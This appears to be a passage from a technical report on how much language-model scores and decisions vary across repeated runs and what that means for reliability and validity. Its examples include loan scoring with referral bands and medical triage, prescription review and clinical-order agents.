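When the model returns scores, averaging them is better than voting. A vote treats 71 and 95 as the same pass, while an average uses the difference. If the true score is 71, averaging takes 44 runs to produce a pass 95% of the time, while voting takes 67. Neither method removes an error the model makes on every run, such as the deduction for a gap in employment.

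The lender also has to fix the number of runs in advance. A file with a true score of 68 passes only 31% of the time, but if a loan officer can resubmit it until it passes, it has an 84% chance of passing within five attempts. Unlimited retries would therefore help applicants with persistent loan officers, whatever the merits of their files.

### Referral bands, extra runs and human decisions

Since most changed decisions involve files near the cut, the lender can set a referral band, a range of scores around the cut in which the model's score doesn't decide the outcome. For example, the lender could reject files below 66, approve those at 74 or above, and send the rest to an underwriter. The table shows the results with one run per file and the same applicants as before.

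| Referral band | Files referred | Files approved on one run and rejected on another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11% |
| 68 to 72 | 10% | 4% |
| 66 to 74 | 19% | 1% |
| 62 to 78 | 38% | less than 0.1% |

Having an underwriter read every file that scores within one standard error of the cutoff eliminates about nine-tenths of the direct reversals, but this means reading a fifth of the files. Doubling the width of this band doubles the number of files to read and eliminates few additional reversals. These numbers depend on the standard error near the cutoff, so a lender whose model is noisier there than elsewhere would need a wider band.

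Each edge of the band works like a cut score. With a band from 66 to 74, about one file in five would be referred on one run and decided automatically on another. That is less serious than an approval turning into a rejection, but it still matters to an applicant who scores 65 and whose file an underwriter might have approved.

The lender could also use more runs inside the band. Yagubyan recommends a similar procedure, with 5 to 10 runs to find the close cases and then 20 to 50 on those. Suppose the lender runs each file once, runs those scoring from 66 to 74 another nine times, and decides these by the average of the nine. This takes 2.7 calls per file on average. If the lender repeated the whole procedure, about 5% of applicants would get a different decision, compared with 6% when every file gets three runs. The extra runs help most with files a few points from the cut of 70, while decisions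 on files very close to it remain nearly as unpredictable as before.

For those files, the model can provide no more useful information, and somebody has to decide on other grounds. Essay marking offers a precedent. Lee and Harris describe testing programmes that average two raters' marks when they are close and otherwise send the essay to a more expert rater, whose mark may replace both. Those programmes refer an essay when the raters disagree, while a referral band also covers a file that scores 70 twice.

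Referring a file to a person doesn't guarantee a consistent decision either. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which people agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons between chatbot answers in one set and 66% in another. But an underwriter can ask for a missing bank statement or call the applicant, which adds information that rerunning the model can't provide.

A noise-free model would approve an applicant with a true score of 74 every time, but this model rejects that applicant on one run in six. Inconsistency arguably matters less for applicants right next to the cut score of 70, because any cut score is arbitrary for them. Even a perfectly repeatable model would reject an applicant at 69.9 and approve a practically identical one at 70.1.

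## What variance across runs implies for validity

A lender that has measured its model's noise still doesn't know whether the scores predict repayment. But the noise limits how well they can, because random error weakens a score's correlation with anything else. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

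The true correlation is the correlation between the true scores and an outcome measured without error. Run noise is unrelated to repayment, so it doesn't change the covariance between scores and repayment. But it raises the standard deviation of this lender's scores from 10 points to 10.8, which lowers the correlation, because a correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

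Suppose the lender's true scores correlate at 0.50 with the share of the loan that applicants repay, and its repayment records are exact. With a reliability of 0.86, the observed correlation is 0.46. In the pre-screened pool, where reliability is 0.50, it would be 0.35 if the true correlation stayed the same. But that figure is too high, because the pool's narrower range of true scores also lowers the true correlation. If each point of true score still predicts the same difference in repayment, the true correlation in that pool is about 0.23 and the observed one about 0.16.

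Since no true correlation exceeds 1, an observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies psychometric standards to language models, gives the example of a reliability of 0.40, which caps the correlation at about 0.63. At a reliability of 0.86 the cap is 0.93, so if a lender's scores barely predict repayment, variation across runs can't explain it.

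The outcome used to validate a model can be much noisier than the model's scores. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. Its researchers randomly split the raters in each of 237 occupations into halves, and the two sets of averages correlated at only 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full set. Even an error-free score could then correlate with these ratings at only about 0.30. That maximum is a rough estimate, with a reported interval of 0.14 to 0.40. An employer that validates résumé scores against supervisors' ratings could face a similar limit.

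### What a validation study with one run can show

Suppose a vendor scores 5,000 old loan files once each and finds a correlation of 0.46 between the scores and repayment. This is the right figure for a customer that will also call the model once per file, because it includes the noise that applicants will face. If the scores have a test-retest reliability of 0.86, the vendor could divide by √0.86 and advertise 0.50, but that figure is for noise-free scores, which no applicant receives. Correcting for errors in the repayment records is easier to defend, because those errors don't affect anyone's score.

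The vendor would mislead customers in the same way if it averaged runs only in its study. With ten runs per file, it would find a correlation of 0.50 in the full pool. In a pool with a reliability of 0.50 and the same true correlation, it would find 0.48, while customers who run the model once per file would get 0.35.

A study with more files would only estimate 0.46 more precisely. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an early textbook by the statistician Udny Yule, derives the attenuation result and notes that no increase in the number of observations removes the shortfall.

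A study with one run per file also can't show why a correlation is low. An observed correlation of 0.35 could come from a perfectly steady model with a true correlation of 0.35, or from a noisy one with a reliability of 0.50 and a true correlation of 0.50. Averaging runs would raise the correlation only for the noisy model. The vendor could tell which it has by rerunning a few hundred of the files.

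A correlation only weakly supports a prediction about one person. With a correlation of 0.46, knowing the score reduces the typical error in predicting an applicant's repayment by 11%. Eliminating run noise would raise the reduction only to 13%, because most of what determines repayment isn't in the score.

Noise does more to weaken the claim that a particular applicant deserved to pass. This lender's applicants average 60, so more of them have true scores in the 60s than in the upper 70s, and a score of 73 is more often too high than too low. Applicants who get 73 on one run have true scores averaging about 71, and roughly three in eight have a true score below the cut of 70.

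### Perfect reliability without validity

High reliability leaves room for validity but doesn't produce any. A program that looks up each applicant's surname in a fixed table of numbers will return the same score forever. Its reliability is 1, and its scores say nothing about whether the applicant can afford the loan. (If surnames happen to track ethnicity and ethnicity tracks income, the correlation with repayment may not be exactly zero, which ought to worry the lender more.)

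*When Stability Fails* (2026) gave several language models a fixed table of gene-activity results and asked them to select or rank genes. A standard statistical program supplied the reference answer. The models' answers were often highly stable across runs but agreed poorly with the reference.

A fixed seed can produce perfect reliability artificially. The file that gets 68 with 60% probability and 73 with 40% probability will get 73 every time under one seed and 68 every time under another, and the lender has no reason to prefer either seed. If the seed makes every run identical and the random errors are independent across files, test-retest reliability rises from 0.86 to 1, because each file's error is now the same on every run and counts as part of its true score. The correlation with repayment stays at 0.46. Caching answers has the same effect, since every later run returns the first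 draw.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". They had three small judge models, all long outdated, choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, and repeated every judgment 100 times. They measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which treats the repeated runs like the questions of a test and estimates how much of the variance in their total comes from a shared judgment:

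omega = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ)

Here λᵢ is how strongly run i reflects the shared judgment, θᵢ is that run's error variance, and the errors are independent. With sampling on, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. At temperature 0, it was exactly 1 for all three judges on all three sets of questions, regardless of the judge's quality.

Omega values below 1 are hard to interpret. Omega describes the total of all the runs, and if 100 equally good runs together reach only 0.70, a single run has a reliability of about 0.02, which seems too low to be true. Omega is also meant for quantities, but the verdicts were letters from A to E in a random order. Neither problem affects the result at temperature 0, where there was no variation to measure.

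Greedy decoding is less arbitrary than choosing a seed, but in a long chain of reasoning, picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to the verdict the model would reach most often across sampled runs.

Averaging many runs removes the random variation between them, but the average approaches the model's expected score for the file, which may still be inaccurate. For the lender, averaging raises the correlation with repayment from 0.46 towards a limit of 0.50.

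*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated runs add little information when they share errors. Models rated each item in a benchmark ten times, and the analysis compared only items with the same correct answer, so any correlation between the ratings came from shared mistakes. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one model with highly correlated ratings, doubling the ratings to twenty raised this figure from 1.116 to 1.123, and infinitely many would have raised it to 1.130.

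### Reliability statistics that describe the test material

Zhu compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with an error-free judge and found almost the same KR-20 for both. The comparison also covers two other statistics that a vendor could calculate from a single run of a checklist. Zhu used 15 science questions with ten specific claims each, and constructed 210 answers by including or leaving out claims, so nobody had to judge which claims were present. Haiku returned readable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

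KR-20 depends heavily on the answers themselves, as its formula shows:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of checklist points, pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. In the gold labels, K is 10, about 55% of answers satisfy each point, and the total scores have a standard deviation of 2.16. With these values, the formula gives 0.52 from the gold labels alone, without any judge's scores.

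The near-perfect match between Haiku's KR-20 and the error-free KR-20 is partly luck. If Haiku had made errors at the same rates but independently, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Its actual errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which pushed the coefficient back up. The 180 answers also covered only 13 questions, so the true difference between the two coefficients could be up to 0.07 in either direction.

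In Zhu's simulations, range restriction alone could lower KR-20 from 0.68 to 0.01. A judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers scored 0.451, about the same as the 0.457 for a judge with twice that error rate on a more varied set.

The dependability index takes the pass mark into account. It divides the average squared distance between universe scores and the pass mark by the same average for observed scores. The index therefore depends on how far scores are from the pass mark, not just on whether each decision is right, and it drops when most answers score close to the pass mark. This means it isn't the probability of a correct decision, even though it also runs from 0 to 1.

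The other statistic is Livingston and Lewis's estimate of decision accuracy, which treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set. Even a perfect judge gets a low estimate if a different ten points might have changed the result. The table compares both statistics with the share of Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions that were correct. Where there are two numbers, the first is for Haiku and the second is for a perfect judge.

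| Pass mark, out of 10 | Haiku's correct decisions | Dependability index | Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

At pass marks of 4 and 5, Haiku did better on both statistics than the error-free judge. Zhu therefore recommends also calculating every such statistic on the gold labels. If a perfect judge would get about the same value, the value reflects the answers and the checklist and should not appear in a claim about the judge.

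Simple error rates were much more informative. Haiku credited 10.4% of the missing claims as present and overlooked only 0.1% of the claims that were there, so it passed too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five points. The 30 unreadable outputs also matter, because an applicant whose file produces one still needs a decision. Counting them as wrong decisions lowers accuracy at a pass mark of 5 from 92.8% to 79.5%.

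The study used a single judge and artificial answers that repeated the checklist's wording, so the error rate would probably be higher on real documents. Its argument about the statistics doesn't depend on that rate. Zhu also ran each answer only once, so the study doesn't show how often Haiku's verdicts would have changed across repeated runs.

### Whether consistent answers are more often correct

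Repeated runs might still help a lender spot mistakes, if a model's answers tend to vary more on the cases it gets wrong. Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, tested this with 150 multiple-choice questions from a psychiatry textbook. Three older models answered each question ten times. The correlation between consistency and a correct first answer was 0.34 for GPT-3.5 (according to the abstract; the results section gives 0.30), 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models' ratings of their own confidence didn't predict correctness.

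In a study by Hanss and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times on about 119 questions and got about 95% of those right. On the other 31 or so, its first answer was right only about 40% of the time. An expert who checked only those 31 would have found about three-quarters of GPT-4's errors while reading a fifth of the questions. However, the runs weren't independent, because each new prompt included the model's earlier answers to encourage variation. It is unclear how the results would differ without them.

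Disagreement across runs was a much worse indicator of error in an anatomy test by Gürses and Ceylan (2026), who put 100 questions in Turkish to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, three times each. ChatGPT-4o varied its answer on six questions and gave the same wrong answer every time on nine, so a retest would have missed most of the questions it had trouble with. On 23 of the questions, at least one model was consistently wrong. A faulty answer key probably doesn't explain the worst cases, because two anatomists chose the official answer on all seven questions that five or more models had missed on the first run. The two best models, ChatGPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no consistently wrong answers.

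On harder questions, agreement across runs can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. Agreement always correlated positively with correctness, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on a graduate-level science question, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding later tested newer Claude models on only 48 of the science questions, with ten runs each.

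D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, tested much weaker models on 91 questions about children's hormonal disorders. At a temperature of 0.3, Diabetica-7B gave the same answer in all ten runs on 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. The table shows how much more accurate the consistent answers were in these studies.

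| Model | Study | Condition for "consistent" | Correct overall | Correct when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hanss and colleagues | All 10 runs agree | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Hanss and colleagues | All 10 runs agree | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ding | At least 80% of 50 runs agree | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ding | At least 80% of 10 runs agree | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding | At least 80% of 10 runs agree | 58% | 64% |
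| Diabetica-7B | D'Amario and colleagues | All 10 runs agree | 30% (at temperature 0) | 45% |

Consistent answers were more accurate in every row, but the gain ranged from 4 to 17 percentage points, and the lender can't measure its own gain without gold labels. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions is also unrelated to their content. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions.

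Larger models don't necessarily make fewer stable errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors, which they defined as wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. In two older model families, errors that varied between samples became rarer as the models grew, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector that looked for disagreement among samples was good at finding the varying errors of Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.88 (the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing). Its AUROC was only 0.46 on the stable errors, which by definition show no disagreement.

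In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points, so a majority vote was more likely to confirm an error. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems with mostly wrong answers from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting captured about the same share of the possible improvement on the main mathematics test in either mode.

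Newer results on factual questions also suggest treating disagreement as a warning, but not relying on agreement to show that an answer is correct. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet. However, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These proportions are very uncertain because there were so few errors.

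Asking a different model can expose some errors that reruns miss. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made stable errors. But different models' errors aren't independent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of Ding's science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

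A small difference in consistency also does not show which of two systems is more accurate. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested a medical triage system on 50 scenarios, ten times each. The full system and a simplified version had almost the same consistency, 0.974 and 0.970, but the full system was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios and the simplified version for 43.

### Reliability as one step in a validity argument

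The psychologist Michael Kane's argument-based approach to validity, which he set out in 1992, gives reliability a definite place. In Kane's approach, whoever relies on a score has to state the reasoning that leads from it to the decision and support each step. Later versions usually have four steps. For a lender that rejects an applicant with a score of 68, they are roughly these:

| Step | What the lender assumes | Evidence it needs |
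|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 68 follows from the file and the lender's criteria | Checks that the model read the figures correctly and applied the criteria |
| Generalization | Other runs, and other wordings the lender would accept, would give about the same score | Repeated runs and a G study |
| Extrapolation | Applicants with higher average scores are more likely to repay | Repayment records, including separate results for different groups |
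| Decision | Rejecting applicants below 70 is justified | The costs of defaults and wrongful rejections, and a comparison with alternatives such as referral |

Reliability is evidence for the generalization step, but a test-retest study provides only part of that evidence because it doesn't vary the wording. The lender that fixes its seed has even less, because it hasn't tested other seeds. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a failure at another. If people with gaps in employment repay as reliably as everyone else, a model that always deducts ten points for those gaps will pass every retest but fail at the extrapolation step.

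Extrapolation is often the hardest step to support. Repayment records cover only the people who got a loan. To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender would have to approve some applicants below the cut score or find out from another source how those it rejected later handled credit.

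## Medicine: triage, prescriptions and clinical orders

Repeated measurement is already expected of medical instruments. Before selling a blood test, a manufacturer measures the same samples many times and reports how widely the results spread. A common protocol from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes standards for medical laboratories, calls for two runs a day for 20 days, with two measurements in each run, for a total of 80 results per sample. Analysts then divide the variance into parts within runs, between runs and between days, much as in a G study. Repeating the measurements in several laboratories measures reproducibility. The glucose-meter requirement that claude-opus-5-5 judged three different ways in Suzuki's study was of this kind.

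### What regulators ask of generative devices

The FDA has proposed extending this expectation to AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks makers of AI-enabled devices for evidence of accuracy, reliability and repeatability, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In the same draft, the FDA recommends that labelling describe the validation study's design, including any repeated measurements, and give confidence intervals for all performance estimates. The draft isn't binding, and the FDA put the final version on an agenda's B-list, for lower-priority topics. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability and reliability in line with its intended use, but gives no figure for either.

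Devices built on generative models may get their own rules. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that would grade these devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The paper is not guidance and proposes no policy changes, as the consultancy Innolitics points out in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the grading approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments had arrived by November.

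The discussion paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026). This comparison could lead regulators to overlook repeatability, because a doctor answers each exam question only once.

The FDA has also raised the possibility of using data collected after a device's release to settle questions left open beforehand, though FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. Ordinary patient records would be of little use for measuring run-to-run variation because each patient gets only one output. Someone would have to resubmit a case to find out whether the advice changes.

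FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to an AI device authorised in advance. But a manufacturer that rents its model can't plan for a change that the provider makes without notice.

### Clinical uses outside device rules

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Many clinical uses don't need device authorisation. US law excludes software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets four criteria, and the FDA updated its interpretation of them in January 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains. CITI Program, a training provider, lists examples that typically fit one of the criteria, including guideline-based order sets, drug-interaction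 alerts and ranked lists of treatment options.

The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), this covers some generative AI features if clinicians can understand and verify the logic and data behind the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary and a specific diagnosis. To qualify, the tool must not analyse the image itself. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that software that predicts an imminent event remains a device.

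This policy relies on the clinician to catch mistakes. A doctor who checks a recommendation against the patient's record may well notice a wrong dose, and then it doesn't matter that another run would have got it right. But a doctor can't review a warning or an order that the software left out on this run, even if it would have included it on the next.

The exclusion covers software for health professionals, not advice given directly to patients. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside device rules anyway, because device status depends on the use the company intends, but patients can still ask them whether to go to hospital.

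### Disaster triage and a method from the factory

Manufacturers test measuring tools with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, in which several inspectors each measure the same parts several times with the same gauge. The spread among one inspector's measurements of one part is the repeatability error, and the spread between inspectors is the reproducibility error. The remaining variation comes from real differences between the parts.

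Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, applied this method to GPT-4 in September 2023. Simulated patients replaced the parts, prompts replaced the inspectors, and the model was the gauge. The model was asked to assign each patient a colour under START, a simple protocol for disaster sites: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk, and black for those not expected to survive. With 391 patients, nine prompts and ten runs of each combination, the study produced 35,190 triage decisions.

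Franc and colleagues numbered the colours from 1 to 4 and calculated the range (highest minus lowest) of each set of ten runs. The average range was about 0.63. Dividing an average range by a constant that depends on the number of runs gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

Rerunning a prompt accounted for 14% of the variation and changing the prompt for about 4%. Under the industrial guidelines that Franc and colleagues cite, a tool is adequate for general use if the two together stay below 10%, adequate only for low-risk use from 10% to 30%, and inadequate above 30%. Manufacturers normally apply these limits to standard deviations, but GPT-4's total of 18% is a share of variance. The square root of 0.18 is about 0.42, so GPT-4 was well over the 30% limit rather than in the middle band.

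GPT-4 gave the same triage colour on all ten runs for only 49.3% of the combinations of patient and prompt. In 2.8% of combinations, the ten runs included both red and black. Only 27 of the 391 patients got one colour throughout all 90 runs. The model's choices matched the experts' 63.9% of the time, and most of its errors overstated the urgency.

GPT-4 is long outdated, and the prompts told it to answer with only a colour, which ruled out written reasoning. The study's design is still a useful precedent, with ten runs and nine independently written prompts per patient. The more recent patient-advice and prescription studies tested newer models but ran each case only twice.

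### Advice to patients in separate conversations

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in early July and again about ten days later. A third of the questions described emergencies. Physicians rated each answer without knowing which model or round it came from, and later compared each chatbot's two answers to the same question. They counted a pair as consistent if both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed. A "major" triage inconsistency was a difference of at least two levels on a five-level urgency scale, or a change between emergency care and routine or home care.

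*Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same method as the respiratory study, this time for questions from older people and their carers. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the earlier study. They asked 90 questions but repeated only 30, ten from each level of risk.

| Study and model | Pairs | Consistent | Contradictory | Major triage inconsistency |
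|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, ChatGPT-5.5 | 150 | 94.0% | 1 | 2 (1.3%) |
| Respiratory, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 150 | 89.3% | 3 | 5 (3.3%) |
| Respiratory, Grok 4.1 | 150 | 84.7% | 5 | 8 (5.3%) |
| Depression, ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 30 | 90.0% | 0 | 1 (3.3%) |
| Depression, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 83.3% | 1 | 2 (6.7%) |
| Depression, Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 30 | 73.3% | 2 | 4 (13.3%) |

In the respiratory study, each model's overall quality hardly changed between rounds. Grok gave 111 clinically acceptable answers in the first round and 108 in the second. But its kappa for acceptability was 0.59, which implies that its answers to roughly 24 of the 150 questions switched between acceptable and unacceptable. ChatGPT's answers switched on about seven questions.

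Repeated errors were more common than changes of this kind. The same calculation implies that ChatGPT gave unacceptable answers in both rounds to about 15 questions, and Grok to about 28. The physicians could rate two unacceptable answers as consistent, and Xiao and colleagues warn against assuming that consistent answers are safe. In the first round, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency for 8% of the emergencies, Gemini for 16% and Grok for 22%.

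The respiratory study used the companies' public websites, which showed the model's name but not its exact version, settings or hidden instructions. Some of the differences between rounds could therefore come from updates rather than random variation. The cause doesn't matter to a patient, but a developer would need to know it to fix the problem.

The depression results are much less certain. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on acceptability runs from 74% to 97% for ChatGPT and from 56% to 86% for Doubao. ChatGPT had no contradictions, but its true contradiction rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

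### Prescription review

*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. Each chatbot reviewed the prescriptions twice, 24 hours apart.

| Model | ICC between rounds | Problems found in the first round |
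|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 0.949 | 70% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) | 0.936 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.909 | 65% |
| Qwen | 0.839 | 57% |
| Doubao | 0.818 | 52% |

ChatGPT was among the most repeatable models but missed more than half of the problems, which is why a hospital shouldn't choose a prescription checker by its ICC. The test took place in April and used a ChatGPT model that was small and old even then, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's current products from the table.

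The ICCs may also overstate the models' consistency. Huang and colleagues scored each prescription by the number of problems found, and the ICCs appear to describe those totals. A model that caught a drug interaction on the first day and an overdose on the second would then get the same score both times, even though each review missed a different danger. The score also left out false alarms.

Instability was greatest for drug interactions and for drugs that didn't match the diagnosis. Among specialties, it was greatest in oncology, paediatrics and pain management. The less stable models, Qwen and Doubao, were very consistent on simpler checks, such as whether a drug came in the right form. A hospital could therefore get a good overall reliability coefficient from a model that is least repeatable in the specialties where pharmacists most need help.

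### Similar meaning and stable probabilities

A model can give two diagnoses that mean the same thing but be far less certain of one than of the other. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure meaning and certainty separately in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They tested three models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases from a US network for undiagnosed diseases. They ran each model on each question or case 100 times with each of five prompts, which called for different styles of reasoning, and collected 912,000 responses.

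For meaning, another model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that similar texts get similar lists. The semantic repeatability score is the average similarity between all pairs of responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For certainty, the researchers use the probabilities from which the model draws each token. They calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and average it over all tokens and runs:

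internal repeatability = 1 − average entropy / log₂ k

Here k is the number of candidate tokens considered at each step, which was 30. If the model were always evenly split between two tokens, the entropy would be 1 bit and the score 0.80. If it always gave one of the two a probability of 95%, the score would be 0.94, but a doctor who saw only the answer "meningitis" couldn't tell which of these models wrote it.

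Both scores have weaknesses as measures of clinical reliability. Two long responses that discuss the same symptoms can have similar embeddings even if they end with different diagnoses. Entropy also rises when a model spreads probability across synonyms, even if the choice between them is harmless. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest semantic reproducibility across prompts, but that is little reason to trust its diagnoses.

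According to the abstract, responses to the rare-disease cases varied less than responses to the exam questions. The results show only that repeatability scores differed less between prompts for the rare-disease cases, not that repeated runs on one patient were more alike. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases may leave the model fewer plausible answers, or that longer, more detailed records may make its answers more consistent. They also suggest that the models had never seen these private cases in training and so used generic reasoning whatever the prompt. They tested none of these explanations. If the last one is right, the stability could be a sign that the models' answers contained little specific information.

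GPT-4's repeatability on the exam questions had no significant relationship with a correct diagnosis under four of the five prompts, but on the psychiatry questions of Hanss and colleagues, consistent answers were more often right. The measures may explain the difference, since one compares whole texts and the other compares only the chosen option.

### Clinical orders that change between runs

Some models can now act on a patient's record as well as give advice. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. An agent reads a patient's data and then, if appropriate, sends a request to record an observation, order a test or prescribe a drug. The benchmark normally runs each task once and marks it pass or fail.

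Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each on each of two models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compared the orders the agent placed, including where it sent them. The table covers only tasks in which the agent placed an order at least once.

| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.7 |
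|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Average chance that two runs differ | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders varied on all 43 tasks. On 22 of them, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen perfect consistency. A task counts as varied if any of its five runs differed, and a count like this can only rise with more runs. The average chance that two runs differ is better for comparing studies.

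Some of the differences were technical but would still have affected care. Agents sometimes sent an order to the server's general address instead of the one for that type of request. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses on the real server software, it created the order at the correct one and returned an error at the other. MedAgentBench tells the agent that the order succeeded in either case, so the agent has no reason to try again. Missing orders were equally easy to overlook. In 61 of the 72 Llama runs that lacked an order other runs had placed, the agent declared the task finished. (For some tasks, placing no order may have been the right choice.)

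These rates shouldn't be applied to hospitals' current systems. Both models are small, and the researchers compressed them to four bits per weight so they could run on one consumer graphics card. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at the higher temperature. No agent passed a task on every run while changing what it ordered, so the results show models failing in different ways rather than succeeding unreliably. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might show none of this instability. With better tools, GPT-4.1 had reached a 91% success rate on a revised version of the benchmark, though that figure doesn't measure whether its orders were stable. The benchmark never carried out any orders.

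Compression alone doesn't explain the variation. When the researchers reran Qwen at eight-bit precision, results on the same ten tasks still varied, but the agent now dropped orders instead of sending them to the wrong address.

### Rare contradictions in small studies

The greatest danger to patients is the rare run that tells someone with an emergency to stay home, and running each case twice is a poor way to find it. Suppose a chatbot tells a person with a collapsed lung to call an ambulance 95% of the time and to rest at home 5% of the time. Two runs will agree 90.5% of the time, nearly always on the right advice. Even 20 runs would miss the dangerous answer 36% of the time.

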